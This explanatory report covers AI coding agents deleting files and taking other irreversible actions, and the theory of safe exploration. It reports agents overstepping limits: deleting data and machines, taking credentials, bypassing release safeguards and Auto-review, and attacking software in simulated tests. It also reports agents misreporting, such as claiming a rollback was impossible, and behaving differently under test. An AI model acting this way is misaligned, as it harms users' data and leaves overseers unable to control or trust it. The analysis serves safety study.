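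*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case in which Codex deleted a user's home folder without having decided to delete anything. The user, who was on Windows, had asked Codex to audit the records of its earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command for Git Bash, which runs Linux-style commands on Windows, but put a session record where the name of a program belongs. Git Bash therefore ran the record as a list of commands. The first entry contained Codex's safety instructions, which gave `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a forbidden command. The example was in backticks, which programmers use to mark code in ordinary text, but which tell a shell to run whatever is between them. Git Bash ran the example and deleted the home folder. Codex's command also discarded error messages, so nothing alerted the user while it ran.

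TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026), a short anonymous commentary, says the task was to delete a test environment. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to folders elsewhere. A deletion that follows these links removes the files in the linked folders. The mechanism is plausible, but an allegation and an anonymous commentary are much weaker evidence than the statements from Railway, Replit and OpenAI.

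Other reports rest mainly on what one user said:

- Shortly after Anthropic launched its general-purpose agent Claude Cowork in January 2026, Nick Davidov, who founded a venture capital firm, asked it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files only. According to Docker, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files.
- In March 2026 a user of Codex on Windows reported that the agent had deleted files outside the project folder. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the user's post on OpenAI's forum, says that recovery software estimated 18 days of continuous work to get the files back.
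- In April 2026 Codex was rewriting a project in another programming language, judged the new version "complete enough", and deleted the user's entire project. Vaughan notes that the automated reviewer had approved the command. He names the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI published its preview safety report on that model only in June, so it was probably an earlier one.
- Around November 2026 lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, complained that GPT-6 Sol had done more than $10,000 of damage when asked to restart a server.

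### A physical case

An older accident shows the same kind of failure, but with harm that no backup could undo. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and its January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the vehicle's side, so the taxi began to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

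Pulling over after a crash is normally safer because it clears the road, but here it was disastrous because the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after such a collision. The change protected other pedestrians but could not undo the woman's injuries. The taxi wasn't built around a language model, and its software chose from far fewer actions than a coding agent does, so the case is weak evidence of how often today's agents fail. Its cause is better documented than those of most of the file deletions, however, because investigators had the vehicle's recordings.

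### One step or a chain of steps?

In most of these cases one action caused the harm, but the agent reached it through a series of steps. At PocketOS the agent chose a remedy, searched for a token and sent the request, and it could have stopped harmlessly at any point before sending it. In the tilde case, creating a folder with an odd name did no harm by itself, but it set up the mistake the agent made when it tidied up, possibly much later. The Cruise taxi made things worse after the collision, when it had already stopped.

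Not all of the earlier steps gave useful warning. The coding agent in the PocketOS session searched unrelated files for credentials before the deletion, which was suspicious enough that someone watching could have intervened. JANUS, the guard model that looks for warning signs early in a run, is meant for cases like this. The user who asked Codex to audit its records had no such opportunity, because reading a log is a harmless request and the destructive part was hidden inside the log.

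A more consistent pattern is that a name referred to something the agent did not expect. `$HOME` meant the user's own folder rather than a temporary one, a tilde meant the home folder rather than a folder called "~", and a link inside a test environment led to live files. The agent at PocketOS later wrote that it had expected its deletion to affect staging only. Had the names meant what the agents assumed, most of these commands would have been routine cleanup. The mistakes are therefore hard to see in the text of the command, because `rm -rf "$HOME"` looks the same whether HOME points to a temporary folder or to all of the user's own files.

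Osogami's argument about long sequences of actions only partly applies to these cases, because the sequences were short. A step limit would have had to be very low to stop the agent at PocketOS.

### What an agent's confession is worth

None of these cases suggests a long-term goal. Each step had an obvious use in the task, even where the user had forbidden it, and none of the deletions gained the agent anything after the task ended. Most look like overeager actions, honest mistakes or both. At PocketOS, the agent went beyond its task when it took the token and decided to delete a volume, and it was also wrong about the deletion's scope.

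The best-known evidence about motives is much weaker than this. Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, and Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had acted without being asked.

Crane could check some of this against the session's record, which would show whether anyone had requested a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. The record can't confirm that the agent made the guess. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text so far, which by then included the agent's instructions, the deletion and a demand for reasons. It could have written the same sentence without ever having considered which environment the volume belonged to.

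The agent's confession may even overstate the offence. The rule it quoted from its instructions forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a cloud provider's volumes. The agent treated the deletion as a still worse breach of the same rule. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent was considering the rule when it acted. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account depended heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent decided deletion was "a reasonable step" also goes beyond what Railway could learn from its records of the request.

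Replit's agent is a clearer warning because it was wrong about a fact its user could test. It wrote that a rollback was impossible, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could restore. It also wrote that it had "panicked". People often use this word when they apologise for a rash decision, so a model trained on their writing can produce it whether or not anything like panic took place.

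Investigators can still use a confession as a list of things to check, but they would learn more by rebuilding the situation and running the agent in it many times. If the agent deleted the volume in 40 of 100 runs when the volume's name included "staging", but in 5 of 100 when it included "production", that would be good evidence that the name influenced the agent, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

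### Why the cases give no rate

One well-attested case proves that a failure can happen, but even a large collection of cases doesn't show how often it happens. The security company Cyera has collected 188 cases. It sells products that protect companies' data, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Even if every case is accurate, calculating a failure rate requires the total number of tasks agents performed, which collections made from public reports don't include. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, and about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

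The count could be too low or too high. Companies have little reason to publicise their losses, some users may not notice a missing file for months, and people are unlikely to report an unauthorised deletion that did no damage. If the PocketOS agent had deleted a staging volume that nobody needed, it would have been just as overeager, but Crane probably would not have written the post that drew more than 6.8 million views. The count could be too high because several outlets may cover one incident, and a careless collector may count it more than once.

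Comparisons between models have the same gap. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him. The cluster of complaints in July 2026 may not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was unusually dangerous, because the release of a flagship model brings in many users at once, and more of them know what to look for after the first viral complaint. Sizov points out that a handful of users' claims can't establish that the model alone was at fault.

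Vaughan found that every reported Sol deletion in July had happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. This is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people used that mode or how risky their tasks were. A good reason to believe that the sandbox helps is that a command that cannot write outside the project folder cannot delete the rest of the home folder. However, the April case shows that an approved command can still destroy the project itself.

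## How often do agents attempt destructive actions?

Companies that build agents can count tasks as well as failures, so they can calculate failure rates, which public incident reports can't provide. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which publishes a safety-test report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its monitor flagged a seriously unwanted action in 34 of them, or 0.063%. Rates are much higher in tests designed to tempt agents into mistakes, where one model failed 64% of the time. These tests show what an agent does once it is already in a difficult situation, while the replay estimates how often trouble arises in ordinary work.

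### A test built around users' edits

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. For example, an agent might find a change it didn't recognise and restore the older version of the file, erasing the user's work. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced a test in which testers plant user edits in the workspace, give the agent a task, and check whether the edits survive. A score of 0.75 presumably means that the agent avoided destructive actions in 75% of runs.

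OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a later, harder test. After a long run, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the user's changes intact.

| Model | Release | Destructive actions avoided | User's work preserved in the long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 2025 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | – |
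| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | – |

The first column of scores generally rises until GPT-5.5, with a small dip for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to leave users' edits alone, and its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex had this training too, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company also added instructions to the Codex program telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. These instructions could also explain the model's jump to 0.88, so that score reflects the model together with its instructions.

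This makes the later fall to 0.83 harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. It also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), perhaps because OpenAI retests the latest versions of older models. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of tasks behind these scores. If there were 100, a gap between 0.88 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it would probably be real.

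How often an agent acts destructively can depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions in 88% of runs on the ordinary test but preserved the user's work in only 8% of runs on the long one. It did worst on jobs like tidying up a shared folder, so the 88% figure alone would make such jobs look safer than they are.

An agent can also avoid damage by doing very little. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore reported how often a model completed the task correctly without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in 44% of runs. It avoided overwriting data in 83% of runs, so in 39% it did no damage but failed the task. GPT-5.5 also scored 44% on the combined measure, so its advantage in avoiding damage came entirely from runs in which it didn't complete the task.

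### Payments and messages

Deletion may not be the most common irreversible mistake, even though it dominates user reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tests deliberately included ambiguous instructions, similarly named items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Each model ran with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

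| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

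The rate for transactions is higher than the rate for all outcomes together, so each row probably counts only the tasks that offered an opportunity for that mistake. The rates therefore can't be added together, and they don't show how often each mistake would occur in an ordinary office. They suggest that an agent with a chance to make an unauthorised payment is more likely to take it than an agent with a chance to destroy something. This may be because a purchase can look like part of the job, while the word "delete" prompts caution.

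The most worrying result in the table is for sending out private data, because a disclosure can't be undone. GPT-6 Astra still sent out private data in 4.5% of cases with the confirmation policy, no better than without it. The zero rates for destructive actions are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it tested, and a model with a true rate of about 1% could still complete a few hundred runs without a destructive action.

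### After a refusal

To measure how often its models try to get around a block, OpenAI started each test just after the agent had hit one.

In one test, the software the agent is using blocks an action, for example with a message that access is denied. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to perform the forbidden action in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In another test, the refusal comes from Auto-review, a second model in Codex that judges certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol usually sent a similar command again, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a flaw in the reviewer's setup.

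The gap between 64% and 5% has several possible explanations. Auto-review's message includes an explicit instruction not to try anything similar, whereas an access error may look like an ordinary technical problem. The obstacles in the first test were also mostly low-stakes, so many of the workarounds would have done little harm. OpenAI built both tests after GPT-6 Astra's training had ended, so the model could not have practised on them.

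The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect of explicit wording when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. It gave the model difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every tool, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, the model attacked outside software projects to solve the exercise. It wrote malicious code, submitted it to a project, and invented identities to deceive the developers. Outside a simulation, other people might have copied such code before anyone noticed it.

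When the instructions did not mention internet access, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The agent often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. These results fit OpenAI's diagnosis that its coding agents tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. Users can't list every forbidden action in advance, so the 12% figure is probably more relevant to tasks with loosely written instructions. However, few everyday tasks are as tempting as this one.

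### Replaying ordinary work

OpenAI runs a deployment simulation before release to estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use. It takes coding tasks that its employees gave to Codex, keeps each conversation up to the last user message, and has the new model produce the final turn, which may include many tool calls. Another language model simulates the tools and can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace, so a deletion in the simulation doesn't destroy real data.

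A monitor, also a language model, then reads the result and the agent's written reasoning and assigns a severity from 0 to 4. Low severities are usually for faults such as exaggerating how much work is done. Severity 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples are deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring, disguising an action to get past security controls, and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is only for behaviour that is part of a wider misaligned plan.

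The scale is a poor measure of damage. An agent that carelessly wiped out a company's only database would get a 3, the same as one that deleted a few recoverable cloud files, because neither had a wider plan. The monitor may also miss some honest mistakes, because it looks for misaligned behaviour, which includes carelessness. If an agent reasons sensibly from a wrong belief about which folder a name refers to, its reasoning may contain nothing for the monitor to flag.

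The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model, which is good evidence that the method can detect this kind of change. The company suspects that greater persistence partly caused the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol kept trying for longer at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use heavily, and the effect could be stronger when its instructions emphasised persistence.

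In one case from real internal use, an agent's persistence became destructive. A user authorised it to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which OpenAI's summary numbers 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked. Instead of reporting this, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

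The user had approved a deletion, so checking only whether deletion was allowed would not have stopped the command. The agent also had a clear warning, because the names it was given did not exist where it looked. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden files for access tokens and copied them to a different machine to restart a failed job. The agent at PocketOS had similarly searched for a token.

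On the same 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above from the monitor, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 50,319 tasks, the smaller GPT-6 Sol received 42 such flags (0.083%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 (0.131%). GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were close in the two comparisons, so the measurement seems fairly stable. No model received a severity-4 flag.

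Less serious faults were much more common. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, down from 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often, and the PocketOS deletion depended on such a search.

Most of the 34 serious flags may have had nothing to do with destruction. OpenAI describes four of them, and none is a deletion:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.
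- When a safeguard prevented it from releasing unreviewed code, the agent edited the release script to allow an exception.
- After an application refused to add fake users to a test workspace, the agent wrote them directly into the database through an administrator's connection.
- Asked to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code, the agent gave it every available permission and turned off the approval step.

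In all four cases the agent removed or bypassed something that might have stopped a later mistake. The helper may be the most dangerous, because it would keep acting every hour without anyone approving its steps. But none of the four cases shows that data was lost, so 0.063% is best read as an upper limit on how often the monitor saw a serious destructive action in these tasks.

### What 0.063% means at scale

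At one million tasks a day, a rate of 0.063% would produce 630 flags a day, or about 230,000 a year. Because the rate is based on only 34 flags, the daily figure could be anywhere from roughly 430 to 880 through chance alone. The calculation also assumes that everyone uses agents as OpenAI's employees do, and OpenAI warns that the simulation mainly indicates risk inside the company. Its engineers may set harder tasks than most users, but they are more likely to notice when something goes wrong.

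The monitor's errors matter as well. If precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and the miss rate is the share of serious actions it fails to flag, then

serious actions = flags × precision ÷ (1 − miss rate).

The 630 flags would correspond to 315 serious actions a day if half the flags were wrong and the monitor missed nothing, or 1,260 if every flag was correct but the monitor missed half the serious actions. OpenAI has seen false alarms in related tests. When it tested GPT-6 Astra with longer time limits, for example, the monitor flagged one apparent attempt to get around Auto-review and one apparent attack on a forbidden target, but reviewers found that both flags were mistaken. Missed actions are harder to find because nobody has a reason to look at an unflagged run.

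A serious action may also cause little harm. If the agent deletes cloud data that the owner has backed up, the owner may lose only an hour. A sandbox or a reviewer may stop the command before it runs. On the other hand, the replay starts from a conversation that earlier models helped write, and the new model writes only the last turn. The replay therefore misses problems that the new model would have created several turns earlier, such as an oddly named folder that it later tries to delete.

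OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators and cover different kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's 0.063% is a share of tasks, and if a task involved 20 tool calls on average, the rate per call would be about 0.003%. It includes only behaviour the user would object to, whether or not anyone could undo it. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible covers every irreversible action, including emails the user asked the agent to send.

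An agent is also more likely to exceed its authority at some point as it does more tasks. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents based on GPT-6 Astra, on chains of related tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority kept changing, often without anyone telling it. The agent went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten, about what one would expect if each extra task added a similar risk. Most of these violations would be minor, such as editing a shared document, and OpenAI saw no severe ones. But an agent left running for a month would do many more tasks than either test contained.

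### Do agents behave better when tested?

A low rate is less reassuring if the agent knew it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The agents may have recognized the test from its simulated tools. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

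OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags, so test awareness is less likely to explain the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

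Awareness of being tested could also make the measured rate of destructive actions too high. An agent may delete things carelessly if it believes its environment isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute raised this possibility about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, since the model often considered whether the setting was fake. But it would be risky to discount the attacks for that reason, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before going beyond their limits.

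When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra then received about half as many serious flags, and OpenAI found that it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there.

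This objection is weaker for the figures on destruction than for those on deception. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions would usually be obvious from the commands alone, so a monitor doesn't need the agent's reasoning to detect that the agent has deleted a customer's storage. A monitor is more likely to miss honest mistakes, because the command for a mistaken deletion can look the same as one for routine cleanup.

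## Can an agent learn what is dangerous without trying it?

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. This works when the damage can be undone, but an agent that learns not to delete a live storage volume by deleting one learns too late to prevent the damage. In the best-developed theory of how to avoid this, the agent asks an experienced helper when it meets something unfamiliar, and under certain assumptions it stays safe while needing less and less help. Agents built on language models don't yet meet these assumptions, mainly because they often fail to notice that they need help.

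### Why trial and error fails

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't learn from a wrong choice, because after a single step it is permanently stuck in the state it has reached. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, however much computing power it has. The agent needs either a further assumption about its world or another source of information.

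Theorists usually rule the problem out by assumption. Many assume that the agent returns to its starting state after every episode, so it can be trapped in a bad state only until the next reset. Others assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash.

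The way researchers score an agent can also hide irreversible harm. Some compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches Heaven, with a reward of 1 per step, and the agent reaches Hell, with a reward of 0, the agent falls another point behind at every later step.

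Developers can train a coding agent on disposable copies of a computer and replace any copy it damages, but they can restore a production system only if somebody has kept a backup.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, includes safe exploration. Exploration means taking actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about the world. The paper points out that a little prior knowledge can replace a dangerous experiment. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Engineers often program this knowledge in by hand, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

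The paper also considers having a person check risky actions. People can't check everything, so the agent must judge well which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

To keep an exploring agent from getting stuck, Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as δ-safe if the agent can return to its home state with probability at least δ whenever an operator ends the exploration. With δ = 0.95, a helicopter could land safely at least 95% of the time, whenever its operator recalled it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it rules out some safe exploration. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard ones, which tended to get stuck.

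They also showed that a step can be unsafe even when a way back exists, because the agent may not know what it is. Suppose an agent can step to a place from which the only way home is either up or left, and it doesn't know which. PocketOS was in a similar position the day after its deletion, when Railway held a recent copy of the data but Crane didn't know how to get it back.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns to predict whether it can return to its starting state. The agent learns a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to undo it. Before each action, it estimates how well the reset policy could restore the starting state afterwards. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability that a reset will succeed. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and goes back to the start.

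In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to reset the agent by 78%, without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method matched the final reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training. Some were still needed because the reset policy can't detect every trap early in training. The robot still learned about the cliff partly by falling off it, and an agent can't learn that way when the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

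*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. The agent assigns probabilities to possible models of the world. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then judges each plan by its worst expected result among them. Suppose a storage volume is a test copy in a model with 90% probability, where deleting it is worth 1, and live in another with 9% probability, where deleting it is worth 0. At β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and deletes the volume. At β = 0.95, it considers both models and therefore values deletion at 0.

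Such an agent would try very little, so it can also let a mentor act in its place when the mentor seems likely to do better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it calls on the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never described that event. This guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it no longer applies to deleting a live volume once the mentor has deleted one. The agent's collection of world models must also include a correct one, and the calculations are generally too large to carry out.

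### Surviving every step

In the earlier of their two papers on asking for help, Plaut and colleagues do without models of the world. They give each step a number μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe (in their broad sense of any irreparable harm) at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a catastrophe, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 99% chance, it must be 99.9999% safe at each step. A coding agent that makes 100 tool calls per task would take 10,000 steps in 100 tasks.

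The usual aim in learning theory, a low average error, is therefore too weak. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37%. If it makes 1,000 such mistakes over a million steps, its average error is ten times lower, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 0.004%.

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. They want both this difference and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent sees what the mentor does when asked, but never sees the probabilities of catastrophe. An agent that matches a careless mentor is still dangerous, so the researchers suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application altogether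 if nobody can do it with almost no risk of catastrophe.

### Why occasional questions can fail

The researchers' first theorem shows that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent can ask the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent will have to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will be wrong about 450,000 times. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, while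 the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The theorem holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet, because it still lacks the mentor's answers. An agent would face a similar difficulty at a company with thousands of storage volumes and no naming system, where it could learn that one volume is live and still know nothing about the others.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The positive theorem depends on two assumptions about the mentor's answers. One is local generalisation: what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. If *x* is the present situation, *x*′ an earlier one, and *m*(*x*) the mentor's action in *x*, then

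|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′),

where *L* is a fixed number. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation a short distance away, the extra risk is therefore small.

This assumption holds in the example with the sections, so it can't be enough alone. The mentor's policy must also come from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some policy in the family. In the example, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections, so a few answers never determine the rest. The positive theorem requires either a fixed, finite VC dimension and some randomness in the situations the agent meets, or simplicity by a stricter measure, which removes the need for randomness.

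For a choice between two actions, the agent proceeds as follows at each step:

1. With a small fixed probability it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. It uses the weighted candidates to choose a proposed action.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that same action.
4. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

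The comparison in step 3 requires more than general familiarity. An agent about to delete a volume must recall a similar volume that the mentor deleted. Similar volumes that the mentor kept don't count, even if the agent has seen hundreds of them.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the rule about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. The table shows their combined effect when a single number describes each situation and *L* is 1, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

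| Planned steps | Mistakes | Most risk from one mistake | Total added risk | Share of steps spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent makes more mistakes during a longer run, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk is lower. This happens because the designer sets a stricter familiarity threshold for longer runs. It doesn't mean that a particular agent's accumulated risk shrinks as it works.

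### Earning reward as well

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, so in the 2025 paper Plaut and colleagues extended the result to ordinary rewards. If *R* bounds the total extra risk the agent takes compared with its mentor in the catastrophe problem, then the probability that its actions lead it away from the kinds of states the mentor would reach is at most about *R*. An agent that strays may lose up to one point at every remaining step. Including the loss from poor actions in the states the agent does reach, the total loss over *T* steps is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Since *R* approaches zero for longer runs, so does the average loss per step. The agent earns nearly as much as the mentor and gradually stops asking for help, although it never gets a reset and may never see the same state twice.

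The method scales badly with the dimension *n*, the number of separate quantities needed to describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks is at most about *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), again leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

| Quantities describing a situation (*n*) | Asking over 1 million steps | Asking over 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
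| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The bound on lost reward per step shrinks at the same slow rate. The agent needs a mentor's answer for a situation similar to each one it may meet, and the number of answers required multiplies with each quantity added to the description of a situation. If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, the same spacing takes 100 points to cover a square and 1,000 to cover a cube.

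A language model typically represents a piece of text with thousands of numbers, and the guarantee would be useless if all of them mattered. But the situations an agent meets may differ in far fewer important ways. The theory also assumes that the agent starts with no information about its environment, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about databases before it uses one. Plaut and colleagues expect that a starting collection of examples could improve the bounds considerably, but they have not proved a bound for that case. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

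### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

The algorithm has to measure exactly how far a new situation is from the old ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that learning systems tend to be wrongly confident in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on factory floors.

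Recent agents are also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of completing a task. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. This is mildly encouraging for irreversible actions, because only the earlier estimate can prevent harm.

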